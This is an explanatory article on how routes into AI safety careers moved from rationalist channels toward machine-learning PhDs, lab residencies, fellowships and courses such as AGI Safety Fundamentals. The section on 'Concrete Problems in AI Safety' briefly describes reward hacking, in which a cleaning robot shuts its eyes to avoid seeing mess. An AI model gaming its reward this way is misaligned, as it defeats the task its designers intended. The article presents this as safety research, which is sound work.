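# How machine-learning routes into AI safety overtook rationalist ones

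## How people entered AI safety before 2018

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent or reduce the harms AI systems cause. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) gives this as the simplest account of the field, but adds that it fits awkwardly with how many insiders talk. They often mean something narrower. Sam Bowman, an AI researcher who wrote a guide for newcomers in 2022, described the field as the project of making sure that future AI progress does not end in catastrophe for civilisation. He also warned that the label is vague enough to cover many projects with little connection to that worry. Some people in the field run experiments on models, some write policy, and some do field-building, which is organised work to recruit and train people for a research field.

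Until about 2018, many people who took AI safety jobs came through the rationalist community, a loose network that grew up around one website and one writer. Since then, machine-learning PhDs, training jobs inside AI labs, university groups and paid fellowships with a mentor have grown much faster. The number of people coming through the rationalist community may have fallen, or it may have held steady while the other routes grew. If a forum brings in 20 recruits in a year when the field gains 40, and another 20 in a later year when the field gains 400, its share drops from a half to a twentieth even though its count hasn't changed. Most of the available evidence is about shares, and a falling share doesn't show that fewer people came by that route.

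### The rationalist community

The rationalist community is the people and organisations that grew up around the forum LessWrong and Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on reasoning and AI. Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer and AI theorist, first posted his essays on the blog Overcoming Bias. According to the *Timeline of the rationality community*, he used those posts as the initial content for LessWrong in February 2009, where other people could also publish and argue. The main body of essays, which readers call the Sequences, covers how to weigh evidence, how human judgement goes wrong, and why a machine much more capable than people would not automatically share human values. Readers who came for the essays on cognitive bias would therefore eventually encounter an argument about AI.

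Yudkowsky's other big draw was "Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality", a fan fiction novel in which Harry's adoptive father is a scientist and Harry runs experiments on magic. He published it free online, chapter by chapter, from February 2010 to March 2015. The novel led many young readers to LessWrong, where AI was a regular topic, though AI hardly figures in the plot.

Two organisations encouraged readers to work on AI safety. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 under another name, works on the theory of how to make a very capable AI pursue the goals its makers intend. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) taught the community's reasoning techniques in workshops lasting several days. Bowman writes that these workshops "pushed participants hard to work on AI risks" and that a decent number of long-serving safety researchers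 got involved through rationalism. MIRI's workshops for possible researchers, some run jointly with CFAR, were also an entry route. Both organisations later cut back such programmes. An essay, a forum thread, a workshop or a friend from one of those workshops can each count as a rationalist channel.

### Effective altruism and 80,000 Hours

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement about doing as much good as possible with limited resources. It grew out of the philosopher Peter Singer's arguments about what rich people owe to poor people far away, and attempts to work out which charities achieve most per dollar. Its interest in AI came from a separate argument that global catastrophes could hurt an enormous number of people and few people were working to prevent them, so an extra researcher might make an unusual difference. According to Bowman, this is why EA organisations gave so much attention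 to AI risk, and why people sympathetic to EA with strong computer-science skills drifted towards it. Many of them also hold a view called longtermism, which gives great weight to the effects of present choices on the far future.

80,000 Hours, a careers organisation named after the rough number of hours in a working life, belongs to this movement. Its *AI safety fieldbuilding* gives the organisation's own career guidance, which helps recent graduates and experienced professionals find roles that fit their skills, as an example of field-building. Someone who finds AI safety through the 80,000 Hours website has come through an EA channel, even if they have never heard of the Sequences.

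The rationalist and effective altruism (EA) communities shared many readers. *A taxonomy of EA origin stories* counts 257 survey respondents who had heard of EA through LessWrong, and the *EA Survey 2017 Series* calls LessWrong a "wellspring" of new members for several years, before its community faded. Someone whom 80,000 Hours persuaded in 2016 might therefore have been influenced first by Yudkowsky. But some people found the two sets of ideas separately. When the grant-maker Open Philanthropy surveyed people in these communities in 2020, 13 of 217 mentioned unprompted that they had found two clusters of ideas independently, often rationality and EA. Some of them had known both LessWrong and the charity evaluator GiveWell before learning that the two were connected.

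The paper *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* argues that these communities have merged into one "AI safety epistemic community", with common values and common ways of producing knowledge. That may well describe people already in the field, but it is less useful for working out how they entered, because a merged category does not distinguish a recruit who came from a forum about reasoning from one who came from a student club about charity.

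### Four stages of entry

Entering the field takes years, and different things matter at different stages. The first stage is exposure, when a person encounters the idea that advanced AI could be dangerous, or the community that discusses it. The next is persuasion, when they decide the problem is serious enough to plan a career around. After training, through a degree, course or programme that provides skills and references, they still need a job offer.

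Take an invented person, Clara, who passes through all four.

| Stage | What happens | Channel that earns the credit |
|---|---|---|
| First exposure, 2014 | At 16 she reads Yudkowsky's novel and follows the links to LessWrong | Rationalist |
| Persuasion, 2017 | At 19 she joins an EA group at her university, argues about AI with a friend there for two terms, and switches to computer science | Effective altruism |
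| Training, 2021 | She completes a paid fellowship, running machine-learning experiments under a mentor | Machine-learning route |
| Hiring, 2022 | A lab offers her a job after a coding test and a call to her mentor | The lab's own recruiting |

A survey of where people first heard about AI risk would count Clara as a rationalist recruit, and a survey of what changed their career plans would count her as an EA recruit. The fellowship would list her among its alumni in AI safety jobs, and the lab would consider her an engineer it found through a good reference. All of these records are accurate, but adding them together would count her four times. Comparing survey answers about first exposure from one year with fellowship records from a later year would show a large shift away from rationalist channels that might only reflect the change of question.

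Hiring figures also lag first exposures by years. Clara's first exposure was in 2014 and she was hired in 2022, so any effect the novel had on AI safety through her took eight years to appear in hiring figures. A collapse in rationalist first exposures would also go unnoticed in those figures for a long time. It is even harder to establish whether Clara would have joined the student group anyway. The novel deserves a lot of credit if it is the reason she stopped at the group's table, but little if she would have joined without it. No record settles this, and surveys can only ask people to guess.

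Asya Bergal, who makes grants at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), describes several careers much like this in *The case for AI safety capacity building work*. Ryan Kidd read the novel and LessWrong in high school, but he did not expect human-level AI any time soon until he met the idea again through effective altruism around 2020, six or more years later. During a physics PhD, he helped run the EA group at the University of Queensland, took an online course in AI safety, and applied unsuccessfully to two research institutes. He then joined the pilot of MATS, a mentored research programme, and later became one of its leaders. Marius Hobbhahn's story has no visible rationalist step. In his first week of university in 2015, someone gave him *Superintelligence*, a book on AI risk by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. He took a machine-learning master's and began a PhD to prepare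 for safety work. In 2023 he went through MATS and then founded the safety organisation Apollo Research.

### Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey

The best baseline for the years before 2018 is a survey that Eli Rose ran with Claire Zabel for Open Philanthropy between September and November 2020. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of both AI safety and effective altruism, wanted to know which efforts to bring people into this work had succeeded.

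The survey was by invitation only. Open Philanthropy asked advisers in several fields to name people whose careers looked especially promising and who had drawn notice since about mid-2017. It invited 242 people, offered each $200, and received 217 replies. The survey probably took a typical respondent about three hours, and many questions received fewer than 217 answers.

Although the selection aimed at recent arrivals, most respondents had first encountered the ideas years earlier. Open Philanthropy put their median age at first exposure at 20 and the median year at 2015, a rough estimate based on the difference between two ages. Newcomers seem to take two to four years to become visible to a well-connected adviser. Rose's impression, which lacked clean data, was that most of the influences in the survey happened between 2015 and 2018. The 2020 survey is therefore useful for understanding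 the earlier period, but it provides very little information about programmes that started in 2019 or 2020.

Open Philanthropy defined "EA/EA-adjacent ideas" broadly to include longtermism, work on global catastrophes and the parts of rationalist thought concerned with improving the world. So 2015 is the median year of exposure to this whole group of ideas, and some people will have encountered the case for AI risk later, as Kidd did.

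#### What the respondents credited

The survey measured influence in four ways. Before showing any list, it asked people to name the four factors in their lives that had most increased the good they could expect to do. Rose also counted every mention of an organisation, author or group in the free-text answers to that part. Later, the survey asked people to rate 34 named influences and then choose the best three.

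In Open Philanthropy's scheme, a rating of "slightly helped" earned an influence 1 point, "helped" 3 and "helped a lot" 10, with matching negative scores for hindrance. Respondents could use each of the extreme options only three times. Rose divided each influence's points by the total for all influences. A weighted version also multiplied each respondent's points by a weight based on a small group of advisers' estimates of how much good that person's career would do. A "helped a lot" from someone with a weight of 20 would be worth 200 points, compared with 20 points from someone with a weight of 2. Rose described the advisers' estimates as very uncertain.

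The four measures gave different results, so Rose sorted the highest-scoring influences into tiers instead of ranking them. The first tier contains those that scored well across many of the measures: 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism (which runs the movement's main conferences), local and university EA groups, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and the works of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Singer. The second tier contains OpenAI, CFAR and LessWrong, which scored as well as the first tier on some measures and much worse on others.

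The rationalist community did better than its one entry among the top seven suggests. Open Philanthropy told respondents to keep Yudkowsky's writing, including the Sequences, separate from LessWrong, so the site's second-tier place leaves out the essays that made it famous. CFAR's place rests on its main workshops and on its support for two programmes with MIRI, and Rose split the credit for those programmes evenly between the two organisations. A combined entry for Yudkowsky and everything around him would have done very well, but nobody outside Open Philanthropy can calculate how well, because the public report gives only the ten top scorers on each measure. The survey therefore gives no rationalist share to compare with a later survey's.

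The tiers also mix up the stages of entry. OpenAI is on the list because it hired some of the respondents. Yudkowsky's essays presumably mattered mostly for first exposure and persuasion, while a CFAR workshop might have helped persuade people and, through the contacts they made there, helped them get a job. Respondents were asked what had increased a person's expected impact overall, so they decided for themselves which stage mattered.

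The tiers are uncertain because a few responses can change them. The Centre for Effective Altruism, CFAR and the Future of Humanity Institute ranked third, fourth and fifth in the raw count of top factors, but fewer than 16 people named each. Respondents were also inconsistent. Among 50 whom Rose examined closely, about a fifth named one organisation, author or group as a top factor in their lives, then preferred a different one when shown the list. The broad pattern still holds. Every one of the 34 influences helped somebody, none received more than a tenth of the points, and the best did about 40 times as well as the worst. Before the survey, Rose and Zabel had thought a gap of more than a hundredfold was plausible.

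#### University groups

On the open question about top factors, respondents named EA groups far more often than any other item on the list of 34. Open Philanthropy attributes 64% of the groups' points to university groups by simple count, and 76% after weighting. The groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard account for 44% and 53%, respectively. Nearly all of the 66 groups were general EA groups, though a few were devoted to a single topic, such as reading about AI safety.

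The university route was therefore already strong in the years when rationalist channels were supposedly dominant. But some respondents had founded or run the group they credited, and the concentration in four universities partly reflects which groups were oldest. It may also reflect whom the advisers knew, since Open Philanthropy reports that 61% of the respondents had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities. The breakdown leaves out LessWrong and other rationalist meetups, so it cannot show how a campus group compared with a rationalist one in the same city.

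#### Negative reactions

Rose classed 10 of the 34 influences as rationalist or close to it. On average, more respondents said they felt negatively about these influences than about the others, and more said these had hindered them. To measure feelings, Open Philanthropy discarded the neutral answers and calculated the percentage of the rest that were positive, which shows how common dislike was but doesn't show how strong it was.

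The pattern had exceptions in both directions. Some rationalist organisations and writings scored highly, and the only result too low to fit on the chart, 17% positive, was for an item outside the rationalist group. Reports of actual harm were rare for nearly every item on the list. Several of the disliked items also had a high net impact, which is possible because a workshop can put off a third of its attendees and still change the careers of a few others.

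Even so, this is probably the finding that the survey was least able to support, because nearly everyone who answered had stayed. A student who read some LessWrong in 2014, disliked the tone and did something else instead would never have received an invitation, so the survey reached only people whom the community had repelled partly, if at all. The data don't show whether rationalist channels lost more recruits this way than EA groups did, although the ratings make it a reasonable suspicion.

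#### Who is missing

The survey collected success stories and has almost no information on people who started toward AI safety and left, or who might have started under other conditions. A channel that reached a thousand people and placed ten can therefore look the same as one that reached twenty and placed ten.

The selection of respondents also favoured the communities under study. Advisers suggested people they knew, and some advisers worked at organisations on the list. Open Philanthropy looked for people who knew EA ideas, or someone in the community, well enough that such a personal questionnaire would not seem strange. A machine-learning student who became interested in safety through a supervisor and had never been to an EA event was unlikely to be invited. The survey therefore probably overstates EA and rationalist channels relative to ordinary academic ones. It is less biased between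 EA and rationalist channels, although the funder's ties and the term "EA/EA-adjacent" put effective altruism at the centre.

Finally, the respondents worked in longtermism or were interested in it, and AI safety was only part of that. Many worked or hoped to work on risks from AI, but others worked in biosecurity or on building the EA community, and a good number had not decided. This helps explain Singer's place in the first tier. AI safety researchers alone would probably give him less credit and Yudkowsky more, but this survey cannot confirm that.

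### Personal contact in 2017

In 2017, people who already found the ideas of AI safety convincing apparently still had difficulty learning the subject alone. This account comes from *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, a 2024 appeal for donations by the head of Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong and its sister site for technical research, the Alignment Forum. It describes understanding and contributing to AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) from public writing in 2017 as "basically not possible", or as taking more than 200 hours. The field depended on direct conversation with a few core researchers, mostly around MIRI and Paul Christiano, an influential alignment theorist. By 2020, on the same account, a newcomer needed only 20 to 30 hours of good reading.

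Lightcone was asking for about $3 million when it described this improvement, for which it claims much of the credit. But others support at least part of its account. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, wrote in 2020 that the Alignment Forum had raised the field's teaching materials "from 0.1 to 3 out of 10". Evan Hubinger, now at Anthropic, recalled that he first understood the whole of Christiano's research through a 2018 question-and-answer guide, and he went on to work on that research himself. Lightcone chose these testimonials, but they come from people who were trying to learn the material at the time.

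When Rose divided up the top factors in the 2020 survey that fell into clear categories, about 30% of the credit went to conversations and other direct contact with particular people, twice as much as went to books, essays and other writing. A few individuals had as much influence in this way as whole organisations. Open Philanthropy found that another person played some part in 36% of first exposures, but no single individual had introduced more than two of the 217 respondents. The people who made these introductions were ordinary friends, partners and relatives. Most first exposures came through a website or a book, with no other person involved. The 36% figure depends on how credit is assigned. Where a friend had casually recommended Yudkowsky's novel and the reader then spent months on LessWrong, Rose's narrower count of personal introductions credited the novel and left out the friend,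 a rule that Rose admitted might be inconsistent.

Newcomers probably had more trouble finding the contacts they needed for training than discovering the field. Anyone with an internet connection could find the Sequences in 2015. But to learn what MIRI was working on, or whether their own ideas were any good, people had to know somebody, and it helped a great deal to live in Berkeley or Oxford or to have attended a workshop. Rationalist networks therefore mattered more than a count of first exposures would suggest. The need for contacts would also have shut out capable people who had read everything but knew no one, though how many is unknown. Personal contact remained important even after more reading material became available. In 2022, Bowman still listed private chat groups and informal events in Berkeley and Oxford among the places where researchers discussed their work.

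Lightcone's claim seems too strong for experimental safety research in machine learning. The *Timeline of AI safety* lists "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" under 2016. This paper, by researchers at Google, OpenAI and two Californian universities, described safety as a set of experimental problems in machine learning, such as how to stop a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase. A doctoral student in the field could read it in an afternoon and start work without an introduction to anyone at MIRI.

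## Machine-learning PhDs and lab residencies, 2016 to 2021

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues listed five problems they considered ready for experiments. All five concern accidents, by which they meant unintended harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. They illustrated each problem with a cleaning robot because they thought that discussing extreme scenarios about superintelligent machines could lead to needless speculation.

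### Five problems and how to test them

Amodei and colleagues sorted the problems by where the design goes wrong. A designer may write down the wrong objective, which leads to side effects and reward hacking. The objective may be right but impractical to check often. Or the objective may be right but the system may still cause harm, through risky trial and error or because the world differs from its training data.

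| Problem | How the cleaning robot goes wrong | Experiment the authors suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | It knocks over a vase because that is the fastest way to clean | Reward an agent for moving a block past a lot of vases, change the layout every time, and test whether it avoids them without being told to |
| Reward hacking | It earns reward for seeing no mess, so it shuts its eyes | Build simulated worlds where agents can distort their own senses, and look for training methods that keep them on the real task |
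| Scalable oversight | It must leave people's belongings alone, but it can't keep asking who owns what | Train an agent to play Atari games when it receives its true score only a few times |
| Safe exploration | It tries putting a wet mop in an electrical socket | Build a varied set of toy worlds with traps that a careful agent could predict |
| Distributional shift | It uses harsh factory cleaning materials in an office | Train a speech recogniser on standard recordings, then test whether it knows how unsure it is about noisy or accented speech |

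Doctoral students in machine learning already knew how to do this kind of work, which meant building an environment, training an agent and comparing its score with a baseline. Safe exploration and distributional shift already had a sizeable literature. A conference reviewer could judge a paper about training an agent not to knock over vases without having any opinion on whether AI might end civilisation. Amodei and colleagues contrasted this work with that of MIRI, the rationalist-linked institute, which they described as "at a more philosophical level" and not much concerned with modern machine learning. Olah (2016) announced the paper on Google's research blog in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, writing that it was essential to ground safety concerns "in real machine learning research".

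OpenAI's safety team soon had a good example of such an experiment. Daniel Ziegler, an engineer on the team, described it in *PhD or programming?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. The researchers wanted a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip, but it is hard to write a formula that rewards a good backflip. So they showed a person two clips of the robot at a time and asked which was better. After a few hundred choices, the system had learned a reward function good enough to train the robot. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who had helped write the 2016 list, worked on this research.

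"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" put some of the older community's worries into a form that machine-learning researchers could use. It was less of a break with the older networks than its style suggests. Christiano, who co-wrote it, was one of the theorists newcomers had previously needed to know in person. MIRI had already studied several of the paper's questions, such as what happens when an agent tampers with its own reward, and Christiano and his co-authors thanked a MIRI researcher for helpful discussions.

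In *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, Krakovna (2016) called *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* a milestone. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) describes the earlier paper's scheme as commonly cited and tests three of its problems against real cases to find what the scheme leaves out. It is unknown how many people took up safety work because of the original paper.

### From supervisor to safety team

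Ziegler told Wiblin and Harris that top PhD programmes expect applicants to have done research already, with publications or very good letters from their research supervisors. Getting in is much easier if that research was in machine learning. His own was in formal verification, where he had helped prove that a file system would never lose data. Stanford admitted him anyway, but he found he had a lot of catching up to do.

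The student next finds a supervisor who will allow safety as a topic. They then publish at the field's main conferences, such as NeurIPS and ICML, and often intern for a summer at a company lab, where possible future colleagues can see their work. With a few papers and some references, they apply to be a research scientist on a lab's safety team. Robert Wiblin put the PhD at four to seven years, so someone inspired to apply by the 2016 paper might not have reached a lab until 2021 or later.

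Little of the PhD route requires contact with the rationalist community, but students need a supervisor, and in 2016 few professors supervised work on risks from advanced AI.

### The Center for Human-Compatible AI

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), one of the main academic routes into AI safety, opened at Berkeley in 2016 under Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. Open Philanthropy, a funder close to effective altruism, supported it from the start. Its *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* records a launch grant of $5,555,550 over five years. Open Philanthropy understood that Russell would not announce a centre without substantial new money. It hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would make safety an accepted part of machine learning and help researchers move into the subject.

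CHAI had roughly 25 PhD students by September 2020, according to the *CHAI 2020 Progress Report* (Russell, 2020), and a record six joined that autumn. A Berkeley committee that included several CHAI professors chose the PhD students for the university's wider AI lab, and noticed that more and more applicants named CHAI in their statements. CHAI's students had supervisors, two weekly seminars and special graduate courses, and could mentor interns. CHAI sent most of its papers to selective mainstream conferences because it did not want its ideas to stay within a "relatively small and cloistered AI safety community".

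Some students discovered AI safety at Berkeley. Jaime Fernández Fisac took Russell's 2016 course on human-compatible AI, kept attending the seminar and later became a professor at Princeton. Rohin Shah was studying programming languages when he switched to safety and joined CHAI in autumn 2017. He accepted a job at DeepMind after three years and seven papers.

Shah's destination was not typical of people leaving CHAI. *CHAI 2022 Progress Report* (Russell, 2022) lists six people who left for new jobs between mid-2020 and the end of 2021, one of them after a postdoc rather than a PhD. *CHAI Progress Report May 2022* (Russell, 2023) lists four more PhD graduates from the following period. Of these ten, six took university posts, two joined DeepMind, one joined the new safety organisation FAR.AI and one joined Cruise, a self-driving car company. CHAI was producing future supervisors at least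 as much as lab staff, so part of its effect on recruitment would come years later, through those supervisors' students.

CHAI also ran an internship for people who wanted to try safety research before committing to a PhD. Applicants needed a background in mathematics and computer science, and machine-learning research experience was a strong advantage but not required (CHAI, 2020). Undergraduates, doctoral students and professional engineers could apply. *CHAI 2026 Internship Opportunities* shows that the programme was still recruiting for 2026.

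News of these openings spread partly through the older rationalist channels. CHAI and MIRI issued an early joint call for summer interns. CHAI's assistant director advertised the 2020 internship on LessWrong in *CHAI Internship applications are due by 12/15* (martinfukui, 2019), and added that the centre relied on word of mouth. CHAI's annual workshop grew from 30 people in 2017 to 150 in 2020, but past participants recommended whom to invite. A student could get into CHAI through ordinary Berkeley admissions without having heard of Yudkowsky, or could apply because of a LessWrong post. CHAI's reports do not give the number who took each route.

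### The Open Philanthropy AI Fellowship

In 2018, Open Philanthropy began paying for the PhDs of individual students at any university. Its *AI Fellowship* describes a yearly stipend of $40,000, $10,000 a year for research costs, and tuition and fees, all through the fifth year of the PhD. Applicants sent a CV, up to three letters and a two-page statement about their research interests. Open Philanthropy's staff and outside machine-learning researchers read the applications. The statement had to show either that the planned research was directly valuable or that the applicant was thinking carefully about how it related to catastrophic risks from AI. Fellows were free to change topic, university or internship later.

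Open Philanthropy chose 30 AI fellows from 2018 to 2021, fewer than 3% of applicants. *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* lists seven fellows from more than 180 applicants, chosen for academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning and an interest in making the long-term effects of AI central to their research. In 2019, Open Philanthropy took eight from more than 175. Applications more than doubled to over 380 in 2020, when it took ten. The 2021 announcement gives four fellows from 397 applicants, but Open Philanthropy lists five people under it, and Good Ventures, a foundation that works closely with Open Philanthropy, also gives five, the number used in the total here.

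The fellowship recruited among people who might never have read LessWrong. *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (Bergal, October 2021) advertised it to the mailing list of Women in Machine Learning, a professional network. The fellowship is now paused.

Not all 30 fellows should be counted as safety recruits. Dan Hendrycks, a 2020 fellow, was measuring how models behave in unfamiliar situations, which is close to the last problem on the 2016 list. But Noam Brown, in the first class, had built the first AI to beat top professionals at no-limit poker, and Aidan Gomez, in the second, was trying to scale neural networks towards trillions of parameters. Both had told the funder that they cared about AI's long-term effects, but neither had to work on safety. Many fellows were well into their PhDs when they won the money, so the fellowship may have influenced what they studied without bringing them into research.

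The academic programmes also had people in common. Five of the eleven fellows Open Philanthropy chose in 2022 had been students, interns or collaborators at CHAI. Adding CHAI's students and interns to the fellows would count these people twice.

### Residencies at Google and OpenAI

A residency offered some of the training of a PhD in much less time. Google started the Google Brain Residency in 2016 and later renamed it the Google AI Residency. It paid people to spend about a year doing machine-learning research with the company's scientists. Residents needed programming and mathematical ability, but many came from other sciences and had little or no research experience in machine learning. They learned how to choose a problem, run large experiments and write a paper.

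OpenAI ran two programmes from 2018. Its Fellows programme was a six-month apprenticeship for people moving into AI research from another field. Its Scholars programme gave people from under-represented groups a stipend and a mentor while they studied deep learning and completed a project. In 2021, OpenAI replaced both with a six-month Residency, in which software engineers and researchers from other fields worked on its teams' current projects.

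All these programmes trained people for AI research in general. A resident could work on safety if a mentor did, but most available projects were about making models work better. Neither company appears to have published how many entrants went on to safety jobs. Lab fellowships devoted to safety began in 2023.

The few careers visible in Open Philanthropy's records suggest that a residency often led to a PhD. Two of the ten fellows in the 2020 class had been Google AI residents. Dami Choi spent her year studying the algorithms that train neural networks, and Stanislav Fort spent his on deep-learning theory. Siddharth Karamcheti, a 2019 fellow, came from a similar residency at Facebook. All three went on to doctoral study. They are a poor guide to residents as a whole, since only people who wanted a PhD could win the fellowship. Their careers still show how someone could have years of training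 in machine learning before safety became a formal part of their plans.

### Engineers who left their PhDs

Ziegler left Stanford after two weeks. He had come to AI safety through effective altruism and wanted to work on it, but had no research plan of his own that he thought would make much difference. He took some time off, helped a little with a project at CHAI and then spent six weeks preparing for an interview at OpenAI. He and a housemate worked through a list of about 50 important papers on deep reinforcement learning, reading one or two a day. He reimplemented a handful of the systems and debugged them until they worked, sometimes for 12 hours a day. OpenAI and MIRI both offered him jobs, and he chose OpenAI because he found its approach to safety the most promising. He was still in the field in August 2022, when AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022)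 covered his group's research.

Catherine Olsson spent three years on a PhD in computational neuroscience at New York University, which she found solitary and slow. She wrote to ask about jobs at OpenAI to Greg Brockman, a co-founder she knew slightly from MIT, who was hiring software engineers. Some of her friends worried about the long-term effects of AI, but she told Wiblin and Harris that career prestige and high pay were also among her reasons for going into machine learning. She began to steer her career towards the long term only after joining OpenAI, where she was struck by how few people were thinking seriously about it. She then moved to Google Brain to study how small changes to an image can fool a model, and by 2020 she was helping to run Open Philanthropy's fellowship.

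Both expected that other people could do the same. OpenAI's safety team had about six members in 2018 and was opening a job for a software engineer with no machine-learning experience, who might build a website for collecting human feedback or make experiments run faster. Olsson (2018) wrote a guide for such people, *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness*, because she thought experiments and prototypes could answer some safety questions better than abstract mathematics. She published it with 80,000 Hours, which had been promoting this kind of career for some time. Its archive includes a safety reading list from August 2016 and a review of machine-learning PhDs from June 2017.

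A doctorate was not essential at the newer labs either. An employee of Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, once surveyed its technical staff and found nobody with a PhD in machine learning, though the company had hired two by the time he reported this. He thought Anthropic was unusual, but also a sign of the field's shift towards experiments. By an employer's standards, these engineers had still entered by a machine-learning route, because they could write and debug the code.

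### Eleven careers and one label

Eleven safety researchers interviewed around 2022 had often combined these routes. All had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Three had dropped out of PhDs, and almost all the others had finished one or were working on one. All were also familiar with effective altruism or the rationalist community, and most were active in at least one. Five of the eleven short biographies mention rationalist ideas or writing before the person started safety work, and four include a programme or workshop at MIRI. The interviewers warned that the sample was not random. They presumably found people through contacts in these same communities, so the interviews can't show how many researchers had no ties to either community.

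Alex Turner trained through the machine-learning route, but his first exposure to AI safety was probably rationalist. He read Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel at college in 2016, and a year later, during a PhD in artificial intelligence, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* convinced him that the problem was serious. He studied mathematics from MIRI's research guide, got to know safety researchers and won a place as a CHAI intern in 2018. Then he changed his topic and supervisor. The label "machine-learning route" is accurate for him if it describes only how he acquired his skills and references.

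A PhD doesn't show how someone first heard about AI risk, so a growing number of PhDs in the field is weak evidence that fewer recruits began on LessWrong.

Ramana Kumar fits the label less well, even though he has a doctorate and a job at DeepMind. He read the Sequences when LessWrong was new, and his computer science PhD was about proving theorems by computer, with little direct connection to machine learning. He met contacts and collaborators through a MIRI workshop, and one of those collaborations won a grant. DeepMind was forming its safety team at about that time and already saw him as a candidate. He and Shah would both appear on a list of safety staff with technical PhDs, but Kumar got there with considerable help from a rationalist institution.

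Vael Gates began a neuroscience PhD at Berkeley in 2016 and found CHAI through an interest in computer models of human thinking. CHAI then introduced Gates to AI safety, effective altruism and the rationalist community.

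## University groups, courses and bootcamps, 2020 to 2026

Few universities have anything like CHAI, and a PhD takes years. Since 2020, student organisers and small nonprofits have created shorter routes for people who are curious about AI safety but know nobody in the field. A student might join a weekly reading group, take an introductory course with a facilitator, help a researcher with a part-time project and then attend a full-time engineering bootcamp. The course, project and bootcamp together take about six months, though many people skip some of them. Selection gets harder along the way, from reading groups that take anyone who turns up to bootcamps that set a coding test.

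### From reading group to course

In November 2020, the only regular AI safety activity in Cambridge, England, was a group that met to discuss papers or blog posts. According to EA Cambridge, the local effective altruism organisation, it was unclear whether members had to know machine learning. Regulars had large, random gaps in their knowledge, and keen newcomers soon stopped coming. Someone learning alone could spend months or years on scattered blog posts.

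Richard Ngo, a safety researcher, offered to write a proper syllabus. Between January and March 2021, he and Evan Hubinger taught the course to ten leaders of AI safety groups from around the world, who could then teach it to others. It became known as AGI Safety Fundamentals. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can. For the summer round, the organisers expected about 50 applications and received more than 250. They accepted 168 people and found 28 facilitators.

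The summer course began with an introduction to machine learning. For the next seven weeks, participants read for about two hours a week and met online for an hour and a half, in groups of about five, to discuss what they had read with a facilitator. The syllabus covered the reasons to worry about advanced AI and the main lines of research, though some groups spent the last three weeks on AI governance. Participants could then spend about ten hours on a project of their own. Some had no background in machine learning, so the organisers grouped people by technical skill, knowledge of AI safety and career stage. A few found the readings too philosophical and wanted more about current machine learning.

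About 120 of the 168 participants (71%) came to at least three-quarters of the discussions. Only 83 people returned the feedback form. On average, they rated their chance of pursuing a career in AI safety 10% higher than before the course, but they gave both ratings at the end, recalling the earlier one from memory.

EA Cambridge designed the course for people who had already come across AI risk, perhaps in a book, on LessWrong or through an EA group. It served more to train people than to introduce them to the subject.

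### What the 2022 course changed

The organisers ran a larger round in 2022, making 342 offers from 450 applications at a cost of £440 per student. Only 18 of the 342 people offered places were working on AI safety at the start. Two years later, the organisers looked everyone up online and surveyed the alumni, and they concluded that 123 (37%) were working on it more or less full-time.

The organisers did not claim credit for the whole increase of 105 people. Of these, 85 had already written in their applications that they wanted to work on AI safety, and the organisers thought the course had helped them find good roles sooner. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no plan, and the organisers believed most of them would not have entered the field without the course. Even if the course is credited with all 20, they are about 6% of the people offered a place, at a cost of roughly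 £7,500 each.

This is one of the few attempts by any of these programmes to estimate what would have happened without them, but it had no comparison group. It relied on old application forms and alumni's accounts of their own careers. The organisers did not report what happened to the 108 applicants who received no offer, who would have been an obvious comparison group, although presumably weaker candidates on average. AI safety jobs also multiplied between 2022 and 2024, so some of the 20 might have entered the field later anyway.

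### BlueDot Impact

The course moved to BlueDot Impact, a new nonprofit founded in August 2022, according to its *Who we are* page. BlueDot later renamed the course AI Safety Fundamentals, dropping "AGI" from the name. Its *About us* page reports 400 participants in the first AI safety course in 2022, 900 people trained in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024. By 2026, the total had passed 10,000, and BlueDot had raised $71 million, moved its headquarters to San Francisco and awarded $12.6 million in grants, partly to help people change careers.

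Not all of the 10,000 people went into AI safety. The courses are free and online, and the total includes people who studied biosecurity. The 37% from the 2022 course probably doesn't hold for such a broad intake, especially as many of the 2022 students applied with an AI safety career in mind.

*Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* covers 61 respondents from the AGI Safety Fundamentals course. The vast majority planned to look for a job, internship or fellowship next, but seven weeks of reading gave them little to show an employer.

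### Research projects through SPAR

In spring 2023, Berkeley's student AI safety group, BASIS, brought together 12 researchers and 38 people, most or all of them students, who wanted to try research. The researchers came from organisations including CHAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, a safety lab in Berkeley. The group borrowed the idea from similar programmes at Stanford and Oxford, according to its *Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) at UC Berkeley* (2023). That autumn, groups at Berkeley, Georgia Tech and Stanford ran SPAR together for students anywhere in the world, starting with 18 projects.

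SPAR is part-time and remote. A mentor proposes a project, and mentees work on it for 5 to 20 hours a week over three months, then present their work to AI safety organisations at a Demo Day. SPAR asks mentors for 2 to 10 hours a week and usually wants them to have about as much research experience as a late-stage PhD student. Mentees need a relevant background, but they can keep studying or working while they find out whether they like research. If the project goes well, they have work to show and a mentor who can write them a reference.

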